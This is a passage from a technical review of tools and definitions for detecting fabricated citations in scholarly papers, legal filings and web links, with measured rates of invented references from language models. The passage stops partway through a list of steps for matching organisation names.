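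The safeguards also have gaps. "Prospective" and "retrospective" are 77% similar, so they might count as close counterparts although they describe opposite kinds of study. The key-word rule doesn't detect a swap of "mice" for "rats" because the words are too short. It also checks only the words that appear in the citation, so it can't detect a word the citation has left out.

### Comparing the authors

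The first pass of İlter's algorithm does not check authors. If a reference gives a real title but lists seven people who did not write the paper, as one of Claude Code's did in Stringhini and Blackburn's trial, the algorithm returns *verified*. İlter checked authors only for the 326 unresolved references, by searching for their titles again in arXiv and OpenAlex and comparing the best record's first three author surnames with those in the citation. This separated references with a familiar title and the wrong authors from those with the right authors and a different title, which are often real papers that have been renamed.

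İlter then judged all 326 individually, with Claude preparing the verdicts for review. Forty-six needed further searches of publishers' sites, conference archives and the web. The other 280 verdicts relied on the record already found, the citation itself and general bibliographic knowledge, and no second person checked them independently. Comparing authors also works only if the search found the right paper. The search may find no record for a chimeric reference whose title has changed too much.

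Sakai and colleagues match on titles only, because references often abbreviate authors' names or shorten the list to "et al.". Hallucinator requires both the title and the set of authors to match. It also looks up any DOI or arXiv identifier, because Stringhini and Blackburn found that invented references often have identifiers that lead to other papers. It ignores the year and venue, since people write a conference's name in many ways and a preprint may later appear in a journal. Requiring the authors to match would catch Claude Code's error, but it also raises false alarms when a database lists authors differently from the citation.

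CheckIfExist lowers its score instead of rejecting the match. If the title is more than 80% similar and the authors less than 90%, the score is

confidence = *S*(title) − 0.5 × (100 − *S*(author)),

where *S*(author) is the percentage of the authors that match. A perfect title with entirely wrong authors scores 50, before further deductions of 10 to 20 points for each name that appears to be invented.

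When the first search gives a weak or inconsistent result, CheckIfExist also compares the author lists in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It adds points if at least two authors appear in all three lists, and reports authors missing from any of them as potentially fabricated. This step is meant to expose invented names, but as published it compares the databases with one another, not with the citation. It therefore flags real co-authors if OpenAlex lists only the first author of a Chinese article, and flags every author if one of the databases lacks the paper.

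### Local copies or live indexes

The main designs differ as follows. HalRef and the sources it uses come from the comparison by Badalova and Mayr.

| Tool | Where it looks | What it compares | Reported speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | Title, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0.14 seconds per reference on a MacBook Pro |
| Hallucinator | Nine sources, some available as local copies | Exact title and authors, plus identifiers | 0.14 seconds per reference |
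| CheckIfExist | Crossref, then Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | Title, authors, journal and year | Free; 0.8 seconds between references |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP and OpenAlex | Title, authors and year, plus agreement between databases | No figure |
| RefChecker | Five indexes, then a model's web search | Title, authors, year and identifiers | About $0.04 per paper in one large scan |
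| CiteAudit | Its own memory, the web, then scholarly sites | All main fields, as judged by a model | 1.1 seconds per reference |

HalluCiteChecker and Hallucinator have almost the same overall speed. HalluCiteChecker takes only about 16 milliseconds to match a reference against its local databases, but it spends 86% of its time reading the PDF. Hallucinator runs many lookups at once, which helps offset the frequent waits caused by online services' query limits. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different papers and computers, but it suggests that local databases alone do not make a checker fast.

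Their clearer advantage is privacy. A reviewer may not be allowed to upload a confidential manuscript to an outside service, and some conferences restrict the use of generative AI in reviewing. HalluCiteChecker runs entirely on the reviewer's laptop and uses no generative model. A tool that queries online indexes doesn't have to send them the manuscript, but even the list of cited titles can reveal what the manuscript is about.

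A local copy also makes results repeatable. If a conference fixes the version of the databases, its organisers, reviewers and authors all get the same result for the same paper, which matters when a flag might lead to rejection. Live indexes change and sometimes fail, as OpenAlex did on Hallucinator's deadline day. İlter dealt with this by saving every response, so that others can re-run the audit on the same evidence.

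Using local copies limits coverage. HalluCiteChecker's default databases are strongest in computer science, so it would probably fail to find the Peñalba paper even if it extracted and scored the title well. Users can add other databases. The default ones update automatically, but if a conference fixes their version, references to papers published after that will go unresolved. CheckIfExist's three live indexes cover far more fields and require no installation, but at 0.8 seconds per reference, a list of 100 takes about 80 seconds.

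### When a model searches or judges

RefChecker and CiteAudit add language models that can search the web. Russinovich's *RefChecker* first applies ordinary rules, comparing each reference with records in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology. It selects a reference for closer inspection if it finds no record, if an identifier leads to another paper, if a web address fails, or if the reference has at least three authors and fewer than 60% of them match. A year that is off by one is not enough to trigger this inspection.

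A model must then search the web for the selected references. It has to find a page devoted to the work itself, not just a mention in another paper's reference list. This is a sensible defence against invented references that authors have copied from paper to paper. If the model classifies the work as real, RefChecker compares the title, authors and year it found with those in the citation, and keeps the error if they still disagree. Favourable verdicts therefore get a second check, but an unfavourable verdict can be based on the model's failure to find anything.

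Using a model only for difficult cases keeps the cost down. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that one scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper. At that rate, scanning 5,000 papers would cost $200. The index lookups can run on local databases, and a local model can extract the references, but the web search requires a model from an outside provider. Models can also introduce errors during extraction. According to RefChecker's documentation, GPT-4o may invent DOIs at this stage, and the checker would then look up an identifier that the author never cited.

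*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on models throughout. A vision model reads the pages and extracts the references. The system converts each reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with stored references that it has already verified. If the similarity to one of them exceeds 0.92, it accepts the new reference immediately. If not, it searches Google and reads the top results, and a second model judges whether the title, authors, venue and identifier match them. For references that fail, the system runs a slower search of Google Scholar, publishers' pages and other scholarly sites, followed by a final judgement.

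The memory saves time when many papers cite the same work, but skipping the detailed comparison here is risky. Embeddings are designed to give similar texts similar numbers, so a real reference with one author or key word changed might score above 0.92 and pass without a search. The verdict on a reference can also depend on what the system has checked before. Shi and colleagues use settings meant to make the models' output repeatable, but a later run may still give different verdicts because search results change and providers withdraw old models.

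CiteAudit gives each reference one of two verdicts, "real" or "fake". A reference is fake if the system finds no record or if any main field disagrees with the evidence, with some allowance for names and for preprints that were published later. A real paper cited with the wrong venue can therefore get the same verdict as an invented one, and so can a real report that no search can find. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a system with more useful categories. It labels references "suspicious" if details such as the title and authors contradict the record, and "unvalidatable" if, for example, they cite unpublished manuscripts. It then looks for a PDF of each cited work and checks that the title on the first page matches, which is better evidence than an index entry.

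Another option is to use a model only to clear references. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes an audit in which a small open model searched the web for references that the academic databases lacked. A reference was cleared if the model found the work or recognised a misread footnote. If the model found nothing, people searched by hand, but only for articles with at least two such references. This takes far more labour than RefChecker's approach and misses articles with a single invented reference, but no reference is labelled as invented just because a model's search found nothing.

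## What counts as a fabricated reference

A fabricated reference describes a publication that does not exist. The term is easy to apply when the title, authors and journal are all fictitious. But many faulty references mix errors with correct details of a real publication, and researchers disagree about how many errors make such a reference fabricated.

### Four definitions

The strictest rule belongs to CiteAudit. Shi and colleagues compare five fields with the record: title (*T*), authors (*A*), URL or other identifier (*U*), venue (*V*) and year (*Y*). Their consistency score is

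*S* = *I*(*T*) × *I*(*A*) × *I*(*U*) × *I*(*V*) × *I*(*Y*),

where *I* is 1 if the cited field is consistent with the record and 0 if it is not. A reference is fake if any field is inconsistent, which makes the score zero, or if no record exists.

A "consistent" reference need not match exactly. Titles of academic works may differ only in capitals, punctuation, spacing and hyphens, so the Peñalba reference without its subtitle would fail. Authors may appear in any order, with initials, "et al." or a different transliteration, but a reference fails if it clearly replaces several authors. The venue and year may differ if one version is a preprint and the other is the published paper, provided the years are no more than two apart.

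Shi and colleagues tell the judging model to apply a looser test than the formula. They give it the cited title, authors, venue and year but no identifier, and tell it to report a match if the title and authors agree. The model could well accept a reference that is correct except for its DOI, even though that reference is fake by the formula.

Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, count a reference as fabricated only if the work does not exist or its author list is substantially wrong. They exclude differences in year or venue, changes in publication status and minor variations in names.

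Sakai and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if they can find no corresponding paper. They also count it as fabricated if the closest paper they can find differs from it in two or more important details, such as authors and page numbers, and no reliable source supports the cited version.

The computing-education study *Testing Our Foundations* counts a reference as fabricated only if it meets two conditions. Repeated manual searches must fail to find a valid record for the reference as cited, and the reference must contain verifiably fabricated details, such as an impossible page range. Missing details do not count as fabricated.

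The table applies the four definitions to five hard cases. "Yes" means that the reference counts as fabricated.

| Case | CiteAudit | RefChecker | ACL conferences (Sakai) | Computing education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year is wrong | Yes, unless a preprint explains it | No, a warning | No | No |
| A preprint cited under its later venue | No, within two years | No | No | No |
| A real title with invented authors | Yes | Yes | Only if another detail is wrong | Yes |
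| A real title and authors with another paper's DOI | Yes | No, an error | No | Probably not |
| A real work that no search can find | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |

All four definitions agree only on the preprint. They would also agree on the DOI if the title attached to it were fictitious, because then the cited work would not exist. In the last row, "yes" is a false positive. The computing-education definition avoids this error by requiring evidence that something in the reference is false, but it misses fabrications that nobody can disprove.

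What a study counts as fabricated also depends on how it selects references to check. Sakai and colleagues inspected by hand only references whose titles had no close match in their databases. A reference with a real title but invented authors and wrong page numbers meets their definition, yet they would normally not have inspected it because its title would have matched.

İlter's audit of 50 survey papers shows how much the count depends on the definition. İlter judged 13 references to be fabricated, and also found 41 real works with a faulty identifier and four with an altered title or author name. CiteAudit's formula would count all 58 as fake, and a full comparison of years and venues might add more. Under this formula, errors in the records also add up across fields. If each field of a correct reference had an independent 1% chance of a mismatch because the record was wrong, about 5%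 of correct references would count as fake.

A scheme can add categories without becoming more lenient. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) sort references into 12 types within three classes: real, potential and hallucinated. The potential class covers nicknames, sources that bibliographic indexes omit, such as blog posts, and minor details that appear in no public source. A reference to a real paper still counts as hallucinated if just the year, venue or identifier is wrong.

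*Testing Our Foundations* used an adapted version of this scheme to code 828 references whose listed authors didn't seem to match the publisher's record of the cited paper. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's data. Another 225 had errors in the author field, which the scheme counts as hallucination, though most of these just left out one or more authors. By the study's own definition, probably no more than 17 of the 225 were fabricated, because only 17 of the references it confirmed as fabricated had a real title.

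### Chimeric references

A chimeric reference, as İlter defines it, combines plausible parts, some of them from real publications, into a reference to a publication that does not exist. Nine of the 13 fabricated references were chimeric.

One reference attributes a paper on REPE, a method for multilingual language understanding, to Zhang, Chen and Zhao at the EMNLP 2024 conference. REPE exists, but Zhu and five co-authors published it in "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners" at a different conference, ACL 2024. Another reference lists ContrastiveMix as a long paper on spoken language by Lin, Chen and Liu. It gives the right conference, NAACL 2024, but the real ContrastiveMix is a short paper on information retrieval by Do, Lee and Hwang.

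The reference to Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, has the correct arXiv identifier, but it has an invented author list and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A reference to CodeMixBench also has the correct arXiv identifier, but it has an altered title, the wrong conference and two extra authors.

| Reference | Checks it passes | Checks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| REPE | The method's name is real; the DOI has the right form and prefix for the cited venue | Title, authors, venue, and whether the DOI is the paper's own |
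| ContrastiveMix | The method's name, conference and year are real; the DOI has the right form and prefix | Title, authors, type of paper |
| Self-Refine | The arXiv identifier leads to the Self-Refine paper | Authors, full title |
| CodeMixBench | The arXiv identifier leads to the CodeMixBench paper | Full author list, title, venue |

All four definitions would count these references as fabricated, because each has the wrong title and authors. They are harder to detect than to classify. A tool that checks only whether the identifier leads to the named work would accept the Self-Refine and CodeMixBench references. İlter's automated author comparison singled out only two of the nine chimeric references. Five others had titles so altered that the search no longer led to the real work, and the remaining two looked like real papers whose titles had changed.

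What counts as fabricated is also a matter of judgement. One reference to a well-known paper on direct preference optimisation, a training method, alters the title and gets the first author's given name wrong. İlter does not count it as fabricated because it points to a real, identifiable work, but so does the Self-Refine reference, which has an invented author list. The errors differ in degree, and another coder could reasonably classify them differently.

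### A classification of 100 references from NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 references from 53 of these papers, with a short comment on each. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these references by their most prominent fault.

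| Category | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing overlaps with any real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details are mixed | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder | The entry is unfinished, for example with "Firstname Lastname" as author | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field, but no such work exists | 1 |

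The figure of 66 probably overstates how many references had no real source. One of Ansari's examples of total fabrication is a paper called "Mineclip" by Mehdi Azabou and others, cited with the arXiv identifier of an unrelated paper. Because the identifier works, the reference already overlaps with a real work. The researchers who cited "Mineclip" later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper whose first author is Azabou. Ansari classified as identifier hijacking another reference with the same faults, an invented title and authors with a working arXiv identifier.

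Ansari was the only coder and relied on GPTZero's comments, so the categories describe the list only roughly. The finding that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure is even weaker, because the procedure gave each reference both a primary and a secondary code.

Other studies found a larger share of mixed references. In *Testing Our Foundations*, 13 of the 30 confirmed cases were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with false details. All 17 listed at least some fabricated authors, and seven also listed at least one correct author. Part of the difference arises because that study looked specifically for real titles with the wrong authors. How thoroughly references were checked may also matter, because a mixed reference looks wholly invented until someone traces its parts.

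### What the narrower definitions found

Even under narrow definitions, fabricated references appear in published work. Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker on papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Usually, less than 1% of references were likely fabrications. But in 2025, about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two likely fabrications. Some papers had five or more, and the affected papers included award winners.

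GPTZero's list covers only about 1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned, although one faulty reference was enough for inclusion. This result conflicts with RefChecker's less than it appears to, because the two count different things. GPTZero's list is a minimum, since Shmatko and colleagues write that they found hundreds of such references and present 100 that a person had confirmed. RefChecker counts likely fabrications, and it can label a reference as one because a model failed to find the paper.

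The 295 papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference came from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on natural language processing, and their workshops. Twenty were from 2024, or 0.28% of that year's papers, and 275 were from 2025, or 2.59%. EMNLP 2025 had 154 of them, or 3.7% of its papers. The team stopped checking a paper once it had found one invented reference, so these figures don't show how many each paper contained.

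In computing education, 30 of 464 candidate references were confirmed as fabricated, and they came from 14 papers. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest conference in the study, had three fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers in the proceedings had at least one.

These percentages cannot be used to rank the fields. RefChecker's figure includes only papers with at least two likely fabrications, while the others include any paper with one confirmed case. Neither Sakai and colleagues nor the computing-education study checked every reference in a paper. The increases within a single study are more informative because the method stayed the same.

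### Whether a wrong detail points to a language model

A wrong detail is evidence of machine generation only if models make that error more often than people and their software do. A year that is off by one is weak evidence because authors often copy the date of a preprint. Missing authors are not much stronger evidence. Shmatko and colleagues list dropped authors among the typical errors of language models, but their example of an ordinary "flawed" citation is also missing an author.

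Many authors never type their references. Tay, a university librarian, cites a survey of 97 researchers by Xu and colleagues in which 41.5% copied ready-made bibliography entries without checking them. Such entries can come from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and they can contain errors. İlter found a *Nature* feature attributed to "Jo, A.", a name that probably came from automatically harvested metadata. It resembles the name of the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca. A reference that lists "Firstname Lastname" as its author could also be an entry that a person left unfinished.

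The history of a reference can be misleading too. The preprint *NFL-BA* by Dunn Beltran, Rho and colleagues (2024) cites an invented paper called "Neuralrgb-d", and so does its later NeurIPS version. Ansari found the reference in both and suggested that a language model had learned it from the preprint. The simpler explanation is that it stayed in the bibliography from one version to the next.

Several errors together are stronger evidence than one, especially if they form a pattern. In one of İlter's survey papers, the two names added to the CodeMixBench reference appear again in a reference to a paper that does not exist. A second survey credits real systems to generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". Independent human errors are unlikely to explain either pattern, though İlter rightly adds that the references alone cannot establish the cause.

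The timing is the best evidence that language models are responsible for most of the recent cases. *Testing Our Foundations* drew on 113,588 references in papers published since 2021, and all 30 confirmed fabrications were in papers from 2025 and 2026. People were using reference managers and faulty databases throughout that period. Still, an author can copy a reference that a model invented from Google Scholar or another paper without using a model, so the trend cannot show how a particular reference got into a bibliography.

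## Court decisions and web addresses

Citations of American court decisions and web addresses mainly give a location. A scholarly reference describes a work, so a checker has to decide whether a record fits the description. Looking up a location needs no similarity threshold, but one wrong character can lead to a different decision or page.

### Volume, reporter and page

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give this example of the standard form:

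> Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767, refers to a decision that begins on page 762 of volume 997 of F.2d, the second series of the *Federal Reporter*. A reporter is a series of books containing court decisions. The 767 is a pincite, the page that supports the point at issue. The court and the year follow in parentheses.

Volume, reporter and first page usually identify a single decision, so a citation with one wrong digit points to a different place, whereas an article title with one wrong letter would still pass a similarity check. In briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, Liu and colleagues found that lawyers had typed 216 F.3d 659 for 276 F.3d 659, and 587 U.S. 460 for 567 U.S. 460. Searches can also fail when a citation is shortened. One brief cited "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09", and a search for page 608 found nothing because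 the decision begins on page 599.

An invented citation can point to a real decision. A ChatGPT model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is the location of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A checker that looked up only the numbers would report a match, so it must compare the case name as well. Comparing the year is not enough, because both decisions may be from the same year. One lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision of 27 March 2019 with a database number that belongs to a New York decision of the following day.

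A checker that compares case names has to allow for abbreviations and typing errors, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a trial in which a commercial checker rejected a real citation of *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice* because its database listed the name differently.

### The Free Law Project's lookup service

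The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Its parser, Eyecite, finds case citations in a text and converts variants such as "576 US 644" to the standard "576 U.S. 644". The developers analysed more than 50 million citations and believe that Eyecite recognises every reporter abbreviation in American case law.

The lookup service then searches for each citation among the 18.1 million in CourtListener. The number of decisions is smaller, since one decision can appear in several reporters. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five possible results:

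| Code | Meaning | Example | How a checker should count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | One match | 576 U.S. 644 | Matched, if the case name agrees |
| 300 | Several matches | 1 H. 150 | Unresolved until the name settles it |
| 404 | Known reporter, but no such citation in the database | 1 U.S. 200 | Unresolved |
| 400 | Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | Unresolved |
| 429 | Too many citations | Any after the 250th in a request | Not checked |

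In the ambiguous example, "H." could stand for Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports. Two of these have a case at volume 1, page 150, so the service returns both *Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye* and *Fell v. Parke*. A citation can also match several cases when short decisions share a page.

Long documents can exceed the limit of 250 citations per request. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, so checking it would take at least five requests and, at the permitted 60 citations a minute, about 17 minutes. The service does not look up statutes, law journals or back-references such as "id.". CourtListener also has a web page for manual searches, but Hicks (2026) warns in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it looks up only the first citation in a pasted passage.

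### Unpublished and foreign decisions

Vaquill's *Is CourtListener Reliable and Free?*, a vendor's blog post, puts CourtListener's coverage of precedential American case law at more than 99%. Even if that is right, lawyers also cite much that is not precedential American case law. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or 10%. If nearly all of those 2,854 were real, a failed lookup multiplies the odds that a citation is invented by about 10 at most, which would raise a 1% chance to about 9%.

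Most of the missing citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases. Lawyers use these numbers for unpublished decisions, which courts do not select for printing in a reporter. CourtListener may hold such a decision without its commercial number. A failed search for "2006 WL 644442" is therefore very weak evidence that the decision does not exist, much weaker than a failed search for an ordinary reporter citation. A checker without access to Westlaw should report the Westlaw citation as not checked.

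A checker can sometimes confirm an unpublished decision indirectly. When CourtListener had no entry for 2006 WL 644442, an agent searched the web and found a court document, from a case opened in 2014, that cited the decision. The document is good evidence because it probably predates ChatGPT. A recent document would be weaker evidence, since it could repeat an invented citation or quote one to criticise it.

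Most American cases are in state courts. CourtListener has opinions from state courts, but its dockets and filings are mainly federal. Hicks writes that CourtListener will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

Court decisions from other countries need to be checked against other lists. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, which is generally complete for decisions after 2001. A Canadian tribunal has remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The citation for that tribunal's decision, 2025 HRTO 2715, gives a year, a tribunal and a serial number but no reporter or page, so a parser built for American reporters is unsuitable for citations in that form.

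### How many filings contain invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely used count of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. His database had 2,334 cases on 23 November, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

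The quarterly numbers for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but delays in adding cases to the database may explain part of the fall. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases for earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December, so the database seems to have gained more than 200 older cases since then. The latest quarters may grow in the same way.

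The database also covers countries unevenly. On 10 October, 1,492 of its 2,184 cases were American, according to Vaquill, and Charlotin says American court information is easier to obtain. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month. None of these counts gives a rate, because nobody knows how many filings used a language model or how many invented citations went unnoticed.

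Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations from the output in CourtListener and Westlaw. In early GPT-3.5 models, about 25% of the citations were invented or had the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous cases, than GPT-3.5 did. The rise after 2024 is a reason not to assume that each new model will do better, though the test predates the current generation.

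### How accurate legal checkers are

To test checkers, Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from old briefs and added some model-written summaries of cases. They gave six models access to CourtListener and the web. The last column below covers 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find.

| Model | Non-existent citations caught | Wrong case names caught | Real but missing citations flagged |
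|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 97% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84% | 84% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 49% | 46% |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations came from an easy test. Liu and colleagues made these citations by inventing reporters, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so checking them against a list of real reporters would be enough to catch them. A false page number in a real reporter would be a harder test.

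The models differed more in how they handled real citations that CourtListener lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds of them. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, which can show that the case exists but does not confirm its Westlaw number.

Across all types of error, including misquoted and misdescribed cases, GPT-5 had a recall of 84% and a precision of 41%, while Claude Code had a recall of 63% and a precision of 76%. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, far more than in most filings, so precision in ordinary use would probably be lower.

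Pincites were much harder, partly because a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 caught 53% of the wrong ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations, and the range was 37–61% for court opinions and 52–83% for briefs.

There is very little independent evidence on commercial checkers. The LawSites trial tested one tool, LawDroid's checker, on one brief. The checker caught the citations that the reviewer had made up, but it also rejected, with the same message, real cases that had only a Westlaw number. Clearbrief, which sells a competing checker, says it has solved this problem by mapping Westlaw numbers to its own database (LawSites, *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report*, 2025). Filevine's chief executive says the company's new tools perform at least as well as the leading citators, which track whether later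 courts have overturned a case (Ambrogi, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*, 2026). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025), an often-quoted independent study, tested Lexis and Westlaw tools that write answers to legal questions, so its error rates do not apply to citation checkers.

Georgia Tech announced an open-source alternative, Mellea-LRC, on 30 October 2026. The tool uses language models to extract case citations, check that each one is authentic and judge whether it supports the text. IBM's Mellea framework lets the tool's developers write rules for a model's output as ordinary code, and it repeats the request until the output satisfies them. This makes the output more predictable, but a verdict can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a test on 26 court filings that contained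 false citations, which took about eight minutes per document, but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

### Dead links: invented or expired

A web address may fail because a model invented it or because a real page has moved or disappeared, and the server usually returns the same error message in both cases. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible.

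Web archives help to separate dead addresses that once worked from those that a system made up. The Wayback Machine, the best-known archive, stores dated copies of pages. Rao and colleagues call a dead address stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it has none. They applied this test to 23,269 addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. The first two systems in the table are deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. The others are models with web search.

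| System | Addresses | Dead | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
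| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent web addresses more often than models with web search do (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than the search models did on average. The difference between the two agents is clearer than any difference between the two types of system. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

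The archive test is weakest for dead pages that nobody archived, because it counts them as invented. Suppose that the Wayback Machine holds 80% of the real pages that have since died. For every four stale addresses, there would be one more real page with no copy. These pages would account for nearly half of the 3.5% that appear invented for OpenAI's agent, but only about a tenth of the 13.3% for Gemini's. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they excluded pages that blocked the test, but missing copies inflate the estimates. An archived copy does not prove that a page was real either, because some sites return a page for any address and the archive may have saved one of those.

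Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the models answered questions in 32 fields. The failure rates, which include expired pages, were 4.2% for Gemini, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude. The addresses came from the providers' records of search results and sources, so the rates are weaker evidence of how often a model invents an address when it writes one itself.

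A request can fail even when the page exists, because many academic publishers block automated visitors with a 403 ("forbidden") error. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of such addresses in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. Their free tool, urlhealth, therefore labels an address as probably invented only if the server returns 404 ("not found") and the Wayback Machine has no copy. It labels other errors "unknown", which means "not checked".

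The same three models replaced or removed most of their bad links when given this tool and 435 of the questions. Dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. Between 10% and 20% of the addresses remained unknown. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

### Lists of permitted websites

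Some checkers accept a web citation only if its domain, the part of the address that identifies the site, is on an approved list. A match doesn't show that the page exists. Rao and colleagues suspect that research agents blend patterns from pages they have retrieved into plausible but false addresses, and such an address could easily have a genuine domain. A checker still has to open the page and confirm that it supports the claim.

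The domain is also weak evidence of who wrote a page. A university's site may host student blogs, and a newspaper's may carry advertisements and readers' comments. Approving a whole domain approves all of this material, but a list can instead approve only certain sections or individual pages.

Domains have to match exactly, unlike titles. Techdirt describes a site called News-USA Today, which within two months quoted five non-existent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The site has no connection with the newspaper *USA Today*, but its domain is "news-usa.today", so a checker that removed punctuation, as some do with titles, would find "usatoday" in it. The safe method is to compare the full registered domain, including its ending, with the entry on the approved list.

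Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many invented addresses such lists stop, or how many good sources they exclude. A short list will exclude many useful pages because nobody has reviewed their sites.

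## Names of organisations and products

The name of an organisation or product often comes with no other details to check, unlike a scholarly reference or a court citation. An organisation can have several names or share one with another organisation, so a checker has to work out from the surrounding text which record the writer meant.

Researchers call this task entity linking. An entity linker takes a name in a text and returns the matching record from a list, or "no entry" if no record matches well enough. Most entity linkers are built to connect real names with their records, and their developers worry more about wrong links than missing ones. In a checker for invented names, missing links matter more because every wrong "no entry" can become a false alarm.

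### From a name to a record

*Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) applies the usual steps to chat messages in criminal investigations. Software first finds names in the messages, such as "steve brown", "steve", "Tom" and "Boston", and retrieves the best candidate record for each. A classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate is correct. In the paper's example, it accepts the record for Boston and returns "no entry" for the three personal names. A final step groups "steve brown" and "steve" as one person. Grouping is also useful for checkers, because an invented institute mentioned ten times in a report should produce only one flag.

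Crossref's *Matching funders in scholarly metadata* describes a matcher built for organisations. It takes the funders' names that publishers deposit and looks for them in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a free register of organisations involved in research. For each name, the matcher takes these steps:

1. Normalise the name, so that trivial differences in form do not matter.
2. Look for a country in the name.
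3. Use a search engine to retrieve 15 to 20 ROR records with similar names.
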